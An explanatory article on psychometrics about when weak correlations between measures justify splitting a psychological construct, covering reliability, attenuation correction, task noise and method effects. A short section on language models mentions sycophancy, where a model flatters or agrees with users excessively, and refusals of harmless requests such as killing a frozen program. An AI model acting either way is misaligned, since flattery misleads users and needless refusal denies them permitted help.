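# When weak correlations justify splitting a psychological construct

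## What does it mean to split a psychological construct?

Psychologists study many attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, intelligence and impulsivity. They infer each attribute from tests, and usually several tests are meant to measure the same one. Often the people who score high on one of these tests do not score high on the others. Some researchers then conclude that the attribute is not a single thing and propose replacing it with two or more, while others see the same results and keep it as one.

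In an early case, Kelley and Krey (1934) measured honesty in schoolchildren in two ways, by having the children judge one another and by giving them a word-association test. Campbell and Fiske (1959) reprinted the results in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. The two scores correlated at only .12, so children whose classmates considered them honest were hardly more likely than others to score as honest on the test.

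Self-control shows the same pattern on a much larger scale. Duckworth and Kern pooled 282 samples in a meta-analysis. According to *Interference scores have inadequate concurrent and convergent validity*, the laboratory tasks in that analysis correlated between −.02 and .18 with people's reports of their own self-control.

### The terms of the dispute

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". In the schoolchildren's data, the construct is honesty. A measure is a test, scale or rating whose score researchers take to reflect a construct. The classmates' judgments are one measure of honesty, and the word-association test is another.

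A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. If the correlation is 1, a child's score on one measure exactly determines the score on the other, and if it is 0, the first score doesn't help predict the second with a straight line. The square of the correlation is the share of variance, or spread in the scores, that the two measures have in common. For the two honesty measures, that share is less than 2 percent.

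Reliability is the share of a score's variance that is not random error, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Researchers estimate it by measuring the same thing twice in nearly the same way, for instance by giving the same children the same test again. The classmates' judgments of honesty had a reliability of .80. The word-association test had a reliability of only .38, so about 62% of the variance in its scores was random error.

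Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same construct, and the .12 for honesty is an example of poor convergent validity. Campbell and Fiske treated the difference between reliability and validity as one of degree, with reliability being agreement between very similar methods and validity being agreement between very different ones.

Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different constructs correlate weakly enough to be told apart. The classmates' judgments also lack this kind of validity. Their ratings of honesty and courtesy correlated at .74, almost as high as the reliability of the honesty ratings, so they barely distinguished an honest child from a polite one. Campbell and Fiske proposed checking both kinds of validity together in a table that crosses several traits with several methods (the multitrait-multimethod matrix).

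Splitting a construct means claiming that it is non-unitary, that is, that no single common source accounts for what its measures share, and replacing it with two or more constructs. Cronbach and Meehl considered this a legitimate response when a theory's predictions fail, and gave the division of anxiety into types as an example. But they required new data to test the revised theory, since a theory revised to fit one sample may fit only the peculiarities of that sample.

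### Common causes and composites

Whether a weak correlation threatens a construct at all depends on what kind of thing researchers take the construct to be. In one view it is a common cause of its measures. Methodologists call such a construct reflective, because the measures reflect it. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, gives the example of the autonomy that employees feel they have at work. Employees who feel more of it score higher on items such as "Making my own decisions", and the feeling comes before the answers. For each measure the model is

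x₁ = λ₁ξ + δ₁

Here x₁ is the score on the first measure and ξ is the construct. The loading λ₁ expresses how strongly the construct moves the score, and δ₁ is everything else in the score, which includes both random error and whatever is peculiar to that one measure. Suppose that the δ terms of two measures have nothing to do with each other or with the construct, and that all scores are on a standard scale. The correlation between the measures is then the product of their loadings:

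r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂

Two measures with loadings of .80 correlate at .64, while two with loadings of .35 correlate at .12, the figure for honesty, even though both scores share a single common cause. Measures of a reflective construct should therefore correlate, but how strongly depends on how good the measures are.

In the other view the construct is a composite that its parts define. Methodologists call it formative, and the standard example is socioeconomic status, which researchers assemble from income, education, occupation and wealth. The equation runs the other way:

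η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + ζ

The construct η is now the result of its parts, each γ is the weight of one part, and ζ covers whatever the listed parts leave out. Antonoplis (2022), in *Studying Socioeconomic Status*, points out that graduating from college raises a person's status, but a rise in overall status need not change every part of it. He also gives the example of life stress, which a researcher might measure by adding up divorce, unemployment, widowhood and moving house. The total makes sense even if widows are no more likely than other people to be unemployed. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, notes more generally that the parts of a coherent composite can be uncorrelated, because whoever built it chose them to be different. Weak correlation between measures is therefore evidence against a reflective construct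 but not against a formative one.

Edwards argues that weak correlations among measures do not justify reclassifying a construct as formative. Low correlations may only mean that the reflective measures are badly designed. The formative model predicts nothing about how its parts correlate, so no pattern of correlations can support it. Researchers have to decide from theory, before they look at the data, whether the construct causes its measures or the measures cause the construct.

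Edwards goes further and rejects formative measurement altogether. In his view, a single score made from distinct parts is as ambiguous as a survey question that asks for one rating of three different things. That is a minority position. Kruasom, for one, treats composites as legitimate when researchers justify them. But Antonoplis shows that the ambiguity can lead to contradictory conclusions. In the 2016 American presidential election, people with higher incomes were more likely to vote for Donald Trump, and people with more education were more likely to vote for Hillary Clinton. Higher earners reported less stress, and the better educated reported more. If income and education both measure socioeconomic status, then higher status goes with both less stress and more stress. Antonoplis concludes that researchers should study income and education under their own names. So a composite can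 also deserve a split when its parts relate to other variables in conflicting ways, regardless of how strongly the parts correlate with each other.

### Two errors of naming

Psychologists have known for more than a century that names can mislead in two ways. One is the jingle error, which is to assume that two measures capture the same thing because they have the same name. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, illustrate it with two items from personality questionnaires, "I do unexpected things" and "I can never find anything". Both are labeled "orderliness", though the first seems to concern spontaneity. There are many opportunities for this error. *Psychological measures aren’t toothbrushes* counts 15 different tests called "job satisfaction scale" and 11 called "self-efficacy scale" in the American Psychological Association's database.

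The reverse, the jangle error, is to assume that two measures capture different things because their names differ. Grit, or sustained passion and perseverance for long-term goals, is a well-known possible example. An item such as "I finish whatever I begin" would fit equally well in a test of grit or of conscientiousness, a much older construct. *A Conceptual Framework to Integrate Research Programs on Self-Regulation in Education* reports that conscientiousness and some existing motivation constructs account for most of what grit could explain in academic achievement.

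A jingle error leads researchers to pool or compare results about different things, so findings seem to contradict each other when they do not. Antonoplis found 147 ways of measuring socioeconomic status in 152 articles, and about four in five of those articles gave no theoretical definition of it. A jangle error wastes effort because two groups of researchers establish the same facts about the same attribute without building on each other's work. Wulff and Mata cite a count of more than 38,000 constructs in the association's database, most of which researchers rarely use.

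Hartman (2026), in *Beyond redundancy*, argues that his own field, organizational psychology, worries too much about jangle and too little about jingle. One reason is that standard statistics readily show when two differently named scales overlap, while a difference in meaning under a shared name is harder to detect. The resulting pressure to merge constructs can erase distinctions that matter. Hartman's warning is fair, but splitting a construct corrects a jingle error only when the split is justified. An unjustified split creates a jangle error by giving one attribute two names, so neither splitting a construct nor leaving it whole is the cautious choice by default.

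### Four readings of a weak correlation

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that when two tests of one construct fail to correlate as expected, we cannot tell from the result whether the problem is in the first test, the second test or the idea of the construct. There are at least four possible explanations.

One explanation for a weak correlation is noise. Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them, whether or not they measure the same construct, so a word-association test with a reliability of .38 could not be expected to correlate strongly with anything. Researchers often invoke this explanation for laboratory tasks. In the Stroop task, people name the ink color of a word that spells a different color, and in the go/no-go task, they press a key at some signals and hold back at others. *Within-subject reliability, occasion specificity, and validity of fluctuations* followed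 people through repeated rounds of both. When people made more errors than usual on one task, they made only slightly more on the other, which the study attributes to the poor reliability of these momentary scores. The comparison between people gives this explanation some support, because those who made many errors on one task tended to make many on the other, and this correlation was much stronger.

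A weak correlation can also come from method, because every score depends on how it was obtained as well as on the attribute being measured. Classmates who like a child may rate the child highly on everything, and a word-association test may favor children with large vocabularies. These influences can make two measures diverge even though honesty contributes to both. They can even cancel a real connection. Cronbach and Meehl noted that we should expect a low correlation if a second attribute raises scores on one test and lowers them on the other.

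The method of measurement also makes it hard to interpret the correlations that researchers do find. In *Autism Traits Predict Self-reported Executive Functioning Deficits in Everyday Life*, people filled in five questionnaire scales of self-control and performed five laboratory tasks. Most of the scales correlated well with one another, with several correlations above .60, but hardly at all with the tasks. The paper interprets this as a sign that the scales share a construct that the tasks do not measure. That may be right, but the scales may also correlate because they share a format and the same people described themselves on all of them. *Impulsive dispositions and alcohol* raises this objection to a division of impulsivity into three domains, and argues that the division largely reflected the methods of measurement.

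The measures may also reflect both a general tendency and narrower tendencies specific to each. A child might be more truthful than most in general and still be far more scrupulous about money than about homework. Tests of these two kinds of honesty would correlate, but not strongly. Cronbach and Meehl similarly allowed that even low correlations between questions about dominant behavior, if consistent, support the idea that people differ in a general tendency to dominate. The general construct would then be better for predicting behavior across many situations, and the narrower one for predicting a specific kind of behavior.

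Finally, the measures may capture separate constructs that share little except the name. For example, a good reputation among classmates and a certain pattern of word associations could have different causes and consequences. If so, the correlation would stay low even with better tests and matched methods. This is the only one of the four explanations that requires abandoning the original construct.

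More than one of these explanations can hold at once. In the schoolchildren's data, the low reliability of the word-association test suggests measurement noise, and the .74 correlation between honesty and courtesy suggests a method effect. Given both, the .12 correlation is almost no evidence about whether honesty is one thing. Campbell and Fiske appropriately drew their conclusion about the measures, citing strong method factors and "almost total invalidity", and did not propose two kinds of honesty.

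### Two behaviors of language models

Researchers have begun to ask the same question about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have made such claims about two behaviors. One is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters its user excessively, though researchers disagree on its limits. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models give in to factual challenges, and the least sycophantic on a benchmark that tests how they respond to people who ask for personal advice.

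A model refuses when it declines to do what its user asks, for any reason. It may refuse both a request for bomb-making instructions and a harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Calling both of these refusals doesn't guarantee that the same tendency produces them.

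## Can measurement noise make one trait look like several?

Noise is the easiest explanation for a weak correlation to quantify. Psychologists have had a formula for its effect since 1904. The statistician Karl Pearson had found that pairs of brothers correlated at about .5 on every characteristic he studied, physical or mental. As Traub recounts in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, the psychologist Charles Spearman objected that random error makes such correlations too low. In one of the formula's first uses, he corrected for the error and put the brothers' correlation in mental ability at .8. Pearson replied that the formula was "clearly wrong", since it could produce correlations above 1. Spearman published a proof of the formula in 1907, but values above 1 are still a problem for researchers who use it.

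### Spearman's formula

Suppose that each score is the sum of two parts:

x₁ = t₁ + e₁ and x₂ = t₂ + e₂

The true score t₁ is the average a person would get over endless repetitions of the first test, and e₁ is the random error on one occasion. A true score can reflect more than the construct the test is meant to measure. If a large vocabulary helps children on a word-association test, it helps them every time, so that advantage is part of the true score.

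The derivation assumes that the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores. The errors then add nothing to the covariance of the two tests (a measure of how far the scores vary together, before any adjustment for their spread). They do add to the spread of each test. Since a test's reliability R is a share of variance, the standard deviation of its true scores is √R times the standard deviation s of its observed scores. The correlation ρ₁₂ between the true scores and the correlation r₁₂ between the observed scores are therefore

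ρ₁₂ = cov(t₁, t₂) / (√R₁ s₁ × √R₂ s₂)

r₁₂ = cov(t₁, t₂) / (s₁ × s₂)

and dividing one by the other gives

r₁₂ = ρ₁₂ √(R₁R₂)

This lowering of the correlation is called attenuation. Researchers divide the observed correlation by √(R₁R₂) to get the corrected correlation. Testing more people does not remove attenuation, as the textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out. A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of a correlation that is too low.

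Correcting for unreliability can change whether two tests appear to measure one trait or several. Suppose two tests of self-control correlate at .15. If their reliabilities are .20 and .15, the corrected correlation is .15 / √(.20 × .15), or about .87, and the tests seem to measure nearly the same thing. If their reliabilities are .45 and .40, the corrected correlation is only about .35, and the tests share about an eighth of their true variance. Readers can't tell which case applies if a study reports the .15 without the reliabilities.

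The two measures of honesty in schoolchildren had reliabilities of .80 and .38, so correcting for noise raises their correlation from .12 to about .22. If both had measured exactly the same attribute, the observed correlation would have been about .55 despite the noise. The low reliability of the word-association test therefore explains only part of the disagreement, and something stable, such as the method of measurement, has to explain the rest.

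### The reliability paradox

Many disputes over splitting a construct involve laboratory tasks, which can be reliable in one sense but not in another. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) point out in *The reliability paradox* that experimenters call a task reliable when nearly everyone shows the effect, while researchers who study differences between people call it reliable when it ranks people in the same order each time. The Stroop effect, the slowing that mismatched color words cause, is reliable in the experimenter's sense. It is among the most dependable findings in psychology, and every attempt to reproduce it in one large replication project succeeded.

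They tested three groups of students, 154 people in all, in two sessions three weeks apart. Besides the Stroop and go/no-go tasks, they used five others:

- In the flanker task, people report the direction of an arrow and ignore the arrows around it.
- In the stop-signal task, they respond to a shape unless a tone tells them to stop.
- In the Posner task, a cue usually shows where a target will appear.
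- In the Navon task, they identify either a large letter or the small letters that form it.
- In the SNARC task, they judge the size of numbers, and usually respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large ones with the right.

| Task | Score | Retest reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Go/no-go | Presses when no press was due | .76 and .76 (two groups) |
| Stroop | Slowing on mismatched words | .60 and .66 (two groups) |
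| Flanker | Slowing from conflicting arrows | .40 and .57 (two groups) |
| Stop-signal | Estimated time needed to stop | .36 and .49 (two groups) |
| Posner | Speed gained from a correct cue | .70 |
| SNARC | Speed gained from the matching hand | .22 |
| Navon | Speed advantage of the large letter | 0 |

The Navon result is the extreme case. The students responded faster to the large letter, by a similar average amount in both sessions, but the size of a student's advantage in the first session did not help predict its size in the second, three weeks later. The same students filled in an impulsivity questionnaire, whose five scales had reliabilities between .70 and .91. So the students differed enough, and took enough care, for researchers to measure stable differences between them.

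The explanation lies in how the two traditions treat variation between people. Hedge and colleagues measured retest reliability as

R = between-person variance / (between-person variance + error variance + between-session variance)

where the between-session variance is any shift that affects the whole group, such as an improvement with practice. Between-person variance raises this figure. In a test of whether the average effect differs from zero, the same variance counts as noise, and experimenters have spent decades choosing tasks that keep it small. A task on which everyone slows down by 60 milliseconds is ideal for showing that the effect exists and useless for ranking people.

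Reliability can therefore be low even when errors are small. In the first group, the typical error in a student's flanker score was 15 milliseconds. With a reliability of .40, the students' true scores must have had a standard deviation of about 12 milliseconds. If that standard deviation had been 30 milliseconds, the same error would have given a reliability of about .80.

### Difference scores and narrow ranges

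Most of these scores are differences. The flanker score is a person's average response time with conflicting arrows minus their average with matching arrows. In the first group, the two averages had reliabilities of .66 and .74, but their difference had a reliability of only .40.

The subtraction is meant to remove general speed, which affects both conditions equally. But general speed is also most of what makes people differ in each condition. The subtraction removes this stable variance and keeps the errors of both averages. If the two conditions have the same variance and the same reliability R, have independent errors, and correlate at r, the reliability of the difference is

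R_difference = (R − r) / (1 − r)

If two conditions each have a reliability of .80 and correlate at .70, the difference between their scores has a reliability of .33. Using the scores without subtracting them would raise the reliability, and probably the correlations between tasks, but perhaps only because fast people are fast at everything. A study that found one common ability this way might have found general speed instead.

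A narrow range of people does similar damage. The same test with the same error has a lower reliability in a group of similar people than in a mixed one, so researchers cannot safely borrow a reliability estimate from a different population. Spearman's formula can repair this kind of loss if the reliability comes from the group under study. But selection also lowers the correlation between the true scores themselves. Suppose that two error-free tests correlate at ρ in the whole population, and that a study admits only people within a limited range on one of them, so that the standard deviation on that test falls to a fraction u of its former size. If the relation is linear with even scatter, the correlation in the study is

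ρ_restricted = uρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²)

If two tests correlate at .60 in the population (ρ = .60), and the sample's standard deviation on one of them is half the population's (u = .5), the correlation in the sample falls to .35. More reliable tests would not restore it, because the sample lacks some of the real differences between people in the population. A study of university students can therefore make two tests of the same attribute look only weakly related.

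In many laboratory tasks, people's true effects span a narrow range no matter who participates. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, reason that nobody is truly faster at naming a word's ink color when the word spells a different color. If the average Stroop effect is 60 milliseconds and everyone's true effect is above zero, then the true effects can't have a standard deviation much above 25 milliseconds. A few unusual people can also make a task look more reliable than it is for everyone else. When they reanalyzed one large data set and kept only the 180 of 289 people who were at least 90 percent accurate on all four tasks, the reliability of one flanker task fell from .87 to .56.

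### Trial noise

A person's response time varies a great deal from one trial to the next, and a score is an average over these trials. Rouder and colleagues estimated this trial noise, and the variation in true effects between people, in 24 existing datasets, most of them from Stroop, flanker and similar tasks. One person's response times in one condition typically had a standard deviation of about 200 milliseconds. This was eight times the standard deviation of people's true effects, the differences researchers wanted to measure, which was about 25 milliseconds.

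If each of two conditions has L trials, the error variance of the difference between them is 2σ²/L, where σ is the trial noise. With σ_θ for the standard deviation of the true effects, the reliability is

R = σ_θ² / (σ_θ² + 2σ²/L)

With 100 trials per condition, the reliability is 625 / (625 + 800), or .44. If two tasks both have this reliability, the observed correlation between them will be .44 times the true correlation, so a true correlation of .80 appears as .35. A task's reliability therefore depends on the number of trials. A study with many people but few trials will produce a narrow confidence interval around a correlation that is too weak.

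The same reasoning gives a way to predict how far a longer test would help. Spearman and William Brown independently published the formula in the same issue of a journal in 1910. If a test becomes k times as long, the true part of the total score also becomes k times as large, and its variance grows by k². Errors partly cancel out, so their variance grows only by k. The new reliability is

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

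Eight times as many trials would raise a reliability of .44 to about .86. That is 800 trials per condition, or 1,600 per task, the same number Rouder and colleagues calculate for a standard error of 10 milliseconds. A task with a reliability of .15 would have to be about 23 times as long to reach .80.

The formula assumes that the added trials measure the trait as well as the original ones. But people get tired and bored, and some effects shrink with practice. Adding trials on one day also doesn't average out changes from day to day. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, based on a study of more than 250 people who worked through a set of tasks over several days, concludes that stable estimates of a trait may require more than one session.

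Statistical modeling seems like an easier solution. A hierarchical model treats each trial as a noisy measure of a person's true effect, instead of starting from that person's average. It also treats the true effects as draws from a population, and estimates their spread and correlations at the same time. When trials are noisy, the model pulls individual estimates toward the group average so that noise is no longer mistaken for real differences between people.

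Rouder and colleagues had hoped that such models would recover the true correlations. They simulated studies of 200 people with 100 trials per condition, setting the true correlations themselves. On average, the models' estimates were much closer to the true values than the raw correlations were, but single estimates were unstable. When the true correlation was .20, the estimates ranged from −.29 to .58, and their typical error of .17 was no smaller than that of Spearman's correction. With six tasks, the models' typical error was .19, compared with .59 for Spearman's correction.

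The models' main advantage is that they show how uncertain the estimate is. Their 95% intervals were wide but still slightly too narrow, containing the true correlation in 89% of the two-task simulations. A model can separate noise from real differences on average, but it cannot recover information about individuals that is missing because there were too few trials.

### Do tasks correlate once researchers measure them well?

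Stroop and flanker tasks are both supposed to measure inhibition, the ability to suppress an automatic response. In 12 studies that Rouder and colleagues list, the correlation between the two tasks ranged from −.05 to .23. Some researchers have concluded from such figures that inhibition is not a single ability. Rouder and colleagues don't take a side, because typical studies are too noisy to distinguish a strong true correlation from none.

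That caution is right for the typical study, but some of the studies on their list had far more trials than usual. One research team ran three experiments with 582 people in total and at least 300 trials per condition, and found an average correlation of .03 between the Stroop and flanker effects. The reliabilities ranged from .19 to .70, but correcting for even the least reliable pairing of the two tasks raises .03 only to about .09. Sampling error could hide a modest true correlation here but is very unlikely to hide a strong one.

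Hedge and colleagues' data support the same conclusion, though less clearly. They found a correlation of .14 between Stroop and flanker slowing, or .25 after correction, while Rouder and colleagues' reanalysis, which used stricter rules on errors, put the uncorrected figure at −.05. The correction mattered more for other pairs of scores. It raised the correlation between the go/no-go and stop-signal tasks from .52 to .90, which suggests that these two tasks measure nearly the same thing. But some corrected correlations were negative. People who took longer to stop made more errors because of conflicting arrows, yet those arrows slowed them down less. This looks like a difference in strategy, since some people answer faster but less accurately. Hedge, Powell and colleagues (2022) later argued, in *Strategy and Processing Speed Eclipse Individual Differences in Control Ability*, that such influences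 outweigh differences in control in tasks of this kind. If they are right, near-zero correlations between precise scores might reflect these influences rather than the number of abilities involved.

Even two versions of the same task can produce effects that are almost uncorrelated. *Bilingual advantages in executive functioning* describes an experiment by Timothy Salthouse in which 265 people did a flanker task with arrows and another with letters. The tasks were otherwise identical, and both produced a clear effect, but the two effects correlated at .03. Taken at face value, this would mean that ignoring arrows and ignoring letters are separate abilities.

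Whether noise can explain the result depends on the ratio of noise to true differences, which can't be determined from the correlation alone. Each version had only 50 trials per condition. At the typical ratio of eight to one, a perfect true correlation would appear as about .28, well above what Salthouse found. But in one of the 24 data sets, also from a flanker task, the ratio was about twenty to one. At that ratio, even a perfect correlation would appear as .06, and a result of .03 would be unsurprising.

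Some researchers have begun to collect many more trials from each person. The Beckman Institute's *Beckman researchers advance individual measures of inhibitory control to improve assessment precision* (2025) describes a study by Hyejin Lee, Derek Smith, Caterina Gratton and others, in which nine people did four inhibition tasks over 36 sessions. The team estimated that a precise score for one person takes about 1,000 trials, or roughly an hour of testing, while a widely used flanker test from the US National Institutes of Health has 40 trials.

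The study shows that individuals can be measured precisely, but it cannot determine whether the tasks correlate, because that requires many people as well as many trials. With nine people, an observed correlation of .50 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.25 to .87.

Another approach is to redesign the tasks so that people differ more. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports a flanker task and a combined task that give reliable scores in fewer than 100 trials, using an added feature that makes people process the conflicting information. That would make studies with hundreds of participants practical. However, a redesigned task may not measure quite what the old one did, so a strong correlation between two new tasks would not prove that the old ones measured a single ability.

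Haaf observes in *Rethinking the Reliability Paradox* that researchers who add trials or change the measures are assuming that people's performance is too noisy. But in some tasks people may be very similar. If so, even a perfect test would show that they barely differ, and correlations across people would be a poor way to tell whether one process or several are involved.

### The limits of correction

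Researchers who use Spearman's formula must choose which kind of reliability to put into it. Retest reliability compares two occasions, while split-half reliability compares two parts of one session, such as the odd and even trials. Hedge and colleagues found a retest reliability below .50 for the stop-signal task but a split-half reliability between .82 and .89. They suspect that the split-half figure is partly an artifact, because the task adjusts its difficulty from trial to trial, which makes neighboring trials alike. With retest reliabilities, the formula corrects the correlation between the stop-signal and go/no-go tasks from .52 to .90. With a split-half reliability of .85 for the stop-signal task, the corrected correlation is about .65.

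For a claim about a lasting trait, retest reliability is usually the better choice, because it counts passing moods and fatigue as error. But using it can overcorrect the correlation between two tests if people took both on the same day. Someone who slept badly does worse on both, so the errors are linked and raise the observed correlation. Dividing by the low retest reliability then raises it again. According to Traub, when Brown objected that errors are not truly random, Spearman answered that investigators who find linked errors should improve their design. Giving the two tests on different days is one way to do so.

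Linked errors can push corrected correlations above 1, and so can chance. Spearman blamed sampling error and recommended setting such values to 1, and Schumacker gives the same advice in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*. But doing so hides a sign that the estimate is unstable. In a simulation with a true correlation of .80 and realistic noise, Rouder and colleagues obtained corrected values from .38 to 1.72, with about one in ten above 1. A researcher who gets 1.3 and reports 1.0 seems to have shown that two tests measure the same thing, when the result doesn't establish that.

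Schumacker also passes on a list of cautions about the correction, including that it is no substitute for precise measurement and is not suited to significance tests. But the list ends with the claim that we can use the correction to tell whether a correlation is low because of error or because the two things are really unrelated, which the simulations show is too optimistic when reliability is low.

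The two self-control tests that correlate at .15 show why. With 200 participants, the 95% interval around .15 runs from about .01 to .28. If the tests' reliabilities are .20 and .15, the corrected interval runs from .07 to 1.63. That includes almost every possible positive correlation, so the corrected estimate of .87 is not evidence that the tests measure the same thing. If the reliabilities are .45 and .40, the corrected interval runs from .03 to .67. This interval is still wide, but it excludes correlations near 1, so noise alone cannot explain the disagreement between the tests. Both corrected intervals are too narrow because they treat the reliabilities as known, when researchers have to estimate them from the same small sample.

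## Can the method of measurement hide or create a correlation?

Correcting for noise does not remove the effects of the measurement method. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at .63 with ratings of their voices. He considered this unreasonably high and blamed a halo effect, in which raters who think well of a person give high marks for everything. But Campbell and Fiske pointed out that this argument relies on common sense about how high the correlation should be. To demonstrate a method effect, researchers need to measure several traits with several methods. Otherwise a high correlation may mean either that the traits are alike or that the measures share a method.

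### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske's table of traits crossed with methods contains the correlation between every pair of measures. One of the smallest examples they reprinted comes from G. D. Mayo's 1956 study of 166 people. The traits are intelligence and effort, and the methods are peer ratings and objective measures. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, which are not available for the objective measures.

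| | Intelligence (peers) | Effort (peers) | Intelligence (objective) | Effort (objective) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (peers) | (.85) | | | |
| Effort (peers) | .66 | (.84) | | |
| Intelligence (objective) | .46 | .29 | – | |
| Effort (objective) | .46 | .40 | .10 | – |

Campbell and Fiske look for four things in such a matrix:

- Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero. Here the correlations are .46 for intelligence and .40 for effort.
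- Those correlations should be higher than the ones between measures that share neither trait nor method. Intelligence fails, because the peers' ratings of intelligence correlated just as highly (.46) with the objective measure of effort.
- They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The objective measures pass easily, at .10, but the peer ratings fail, at .66.
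- The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method. Checking this takes at least three traits, since two traits have only one correlation between them.

A researcher would think that intelligence and effort were closely related if they had only the peer ratings, but almost unrelated if they had only the objective measures. Correcting for noise would raise the correlation in the peer ratings from .66 to .78.

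The matrix also shows why a correlation between two measures of one trait means little by itself. In another study, 124 first-year students of clinical psychology rated themselves and the three teammates they had lived with for six days. Their self-ratings of assertiveness correlated at .46 with their teammates' ratings, the same as for intelligence in Mayo's data. But only one of the 42 correlations between assertiveness and another trait across the two methods was higher. Campbell and Fiske counted assertiveness among their best results but considered Mayo's ambiguous. In most of the matrices they collected, method accounted for more of the variance than the traits did.

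### A score as trait, method and error

A simple model shows how large these effects can be. Suppose that each score is the sum of three unrelated parts:

x = λT + μM + e

T is the trait and M is the effect of the method, such as a person's readiness to agree with questionnaire items or, in tests of language models, the influence of a prompt template. λ and μ are their loadings, and e is random error. If all measures have the same loadings and all scores are on a standard scale, two measures correlate at

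r = λ²φ_T + μ²φ_M

where φ_T is the correlation between their traits and φ_M is the correlation between their methods. Either one is 1 when the two measures have that trait or method in common.

Suppose researchers measure patience and persistence, each with a questionnaire and a laboratory task. The trait loadings are .5, the method loadings are .6, the two traits correlate at .3, and the two methods are unrelated.

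| Pair of measures | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Different traits, same method | .25 × .3 + .36 × 1 | .44 |
| Same trait, different methods | .25 × 1 + .36 × 0 | .25 |
| Different traits, different methods | .25 × .3 + .36 × 0 | .08 |

The questionnaires on patience and persistence measure two different traits, while reported patience and patience in the laboratory are the same trait. Someone who saw only the first two correlations would probably conclude the reverse. The third correlation shows why this is wrong, because the two measures of patience correlate three times as strongly as measures that share only the modest link between the traits.

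Spearman's correction for noise does not help here, because method effects are part of the true score. Trait and method together make up .61 of the variance. Dividing by that reliability raises the correlation between different traits to .71, but the correlation between the two measures of patience to only .41. The correction widens the gap between the two correlations, so it would make a researcher more confident in the wrong answer.

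In a 1957 study, Burwen and Campbell looked for a general attitude toward authority that would cover both a person's father and boss. In interviews with 57 people, the two attitudes correlated at .64. On a checklist of descriptive traits, they correlated at only .23. When one attitude was measured by interview and the other by checklist, the correlations were .19 and .08. Campbell and Fiske saw no evidence of a general attitude in these results, and noted that the .64 on its own might have seemed to confirm the theory.

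They were right about the .64, but the other correlations are weak evidence against the theory. The checklist scores had reliabilities of only .24 and .34, so even a perfect underlying correlation would have appeared as about .29, not far above the .23 that the study found. Campbell and Fiske themselves warned that unreliable tests can exaggerate apparent method effects. Marsh et al. extended their framework to use latent correlations, which a statistical model estimates with random error removed.

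### Questionnaires and tasks in research on self-control

Differences in method might also explain why questionnaires and laboratory tasks barely correlated in Duckworth and Kern's *A meta-analysis of the convergent validity of self-control measures* (2011). A team at Stanford University later collected data that can show how far measurement noise accounts for the weak correlation.

Researchers gave 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires to 522 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online piecework. *A large-scale analysis of test-retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures* (Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2017) reports that 150 of them took the battery again after 60 to 228 days (115 on average). *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues, 2019) reports an average retest reliability of .80 for the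 questionnaires and .45 for the tasks. With these reliabilities, a perfect correlation between what a questionnaire and a task measure would appear as .60. But neither kind of measure could predict scores on the other, so noise can't be the main reason they are so weakly related.

The design improved on most earlier studies by including measures of personality, working memory and other attributes as well as self-control. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that researchers who test only supposed measures of impulsivity have little chance of discovering that the concept is flawed. They also observe that some researchers have defended a construct and others have rejected it using correlations of the same size, because nobody compared them with correlations between constructs.

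They then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of dimensions behind many correlations, on the questionnaires and tasks separately. The questionnaires yielded 12 factors and the tasks five. Scores on the task factors, which combine many task scores, were more reliable than scores on single tasks. Yet the task factors explained on average only 1 percent of the variance in self-reported drinking, smoking, health and income, while the questionnaire factors explained 10 percent. Both figures are for people whose data had not gone into the prediction formula. Eisenberg and colleagues concluded that self-regulation, the ability to control one's behavior for the sake of long-term goals, "lacks coherence as a construct".

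Their data better support a narrower conclusion. The Stanford results do not rule out that the questionnaires, the tasks or both fail to measure self-regulation. When Eisenberg and colleagues grouped the questionnaire scores by similarity, one branch contained impulsivity, long-term goals and grit, and they called self-control a reasonable higher-order construct for these measures. If the tasks measure something else, self-control could still be a reasonable construct without them.

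The questionnaires' better predictions don't prove that they measure self-control either. People reported their own outcomes, so the predictors and the outcomes shared a method. Someone who drinks heavily may also infer from the drinking that they are impulsive, and answer the questionnaire accordingly. Asking somebody else can avoid this problem. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* reports that, among French students at low-income schools, the questionnaire teachers filled in had the strongest correlation with behavior and school outcomes, and the behavioral task did worse than the questionnaires. The teachers' questionnaire can't owe its correlation to students describing themselves twice, though teachers' opinions of their students may also influence some school outcomes.

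### Why the two methods diverge

Self-reports and behavioral measures also correlate weakly for constructs other than self-control. In *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020) report that average correlations also lie between 0 and .20 for emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. They attribute part of the weakness to unreliable tasks, but note that some reliable behavioral measures also correlate poorly with self-reports.

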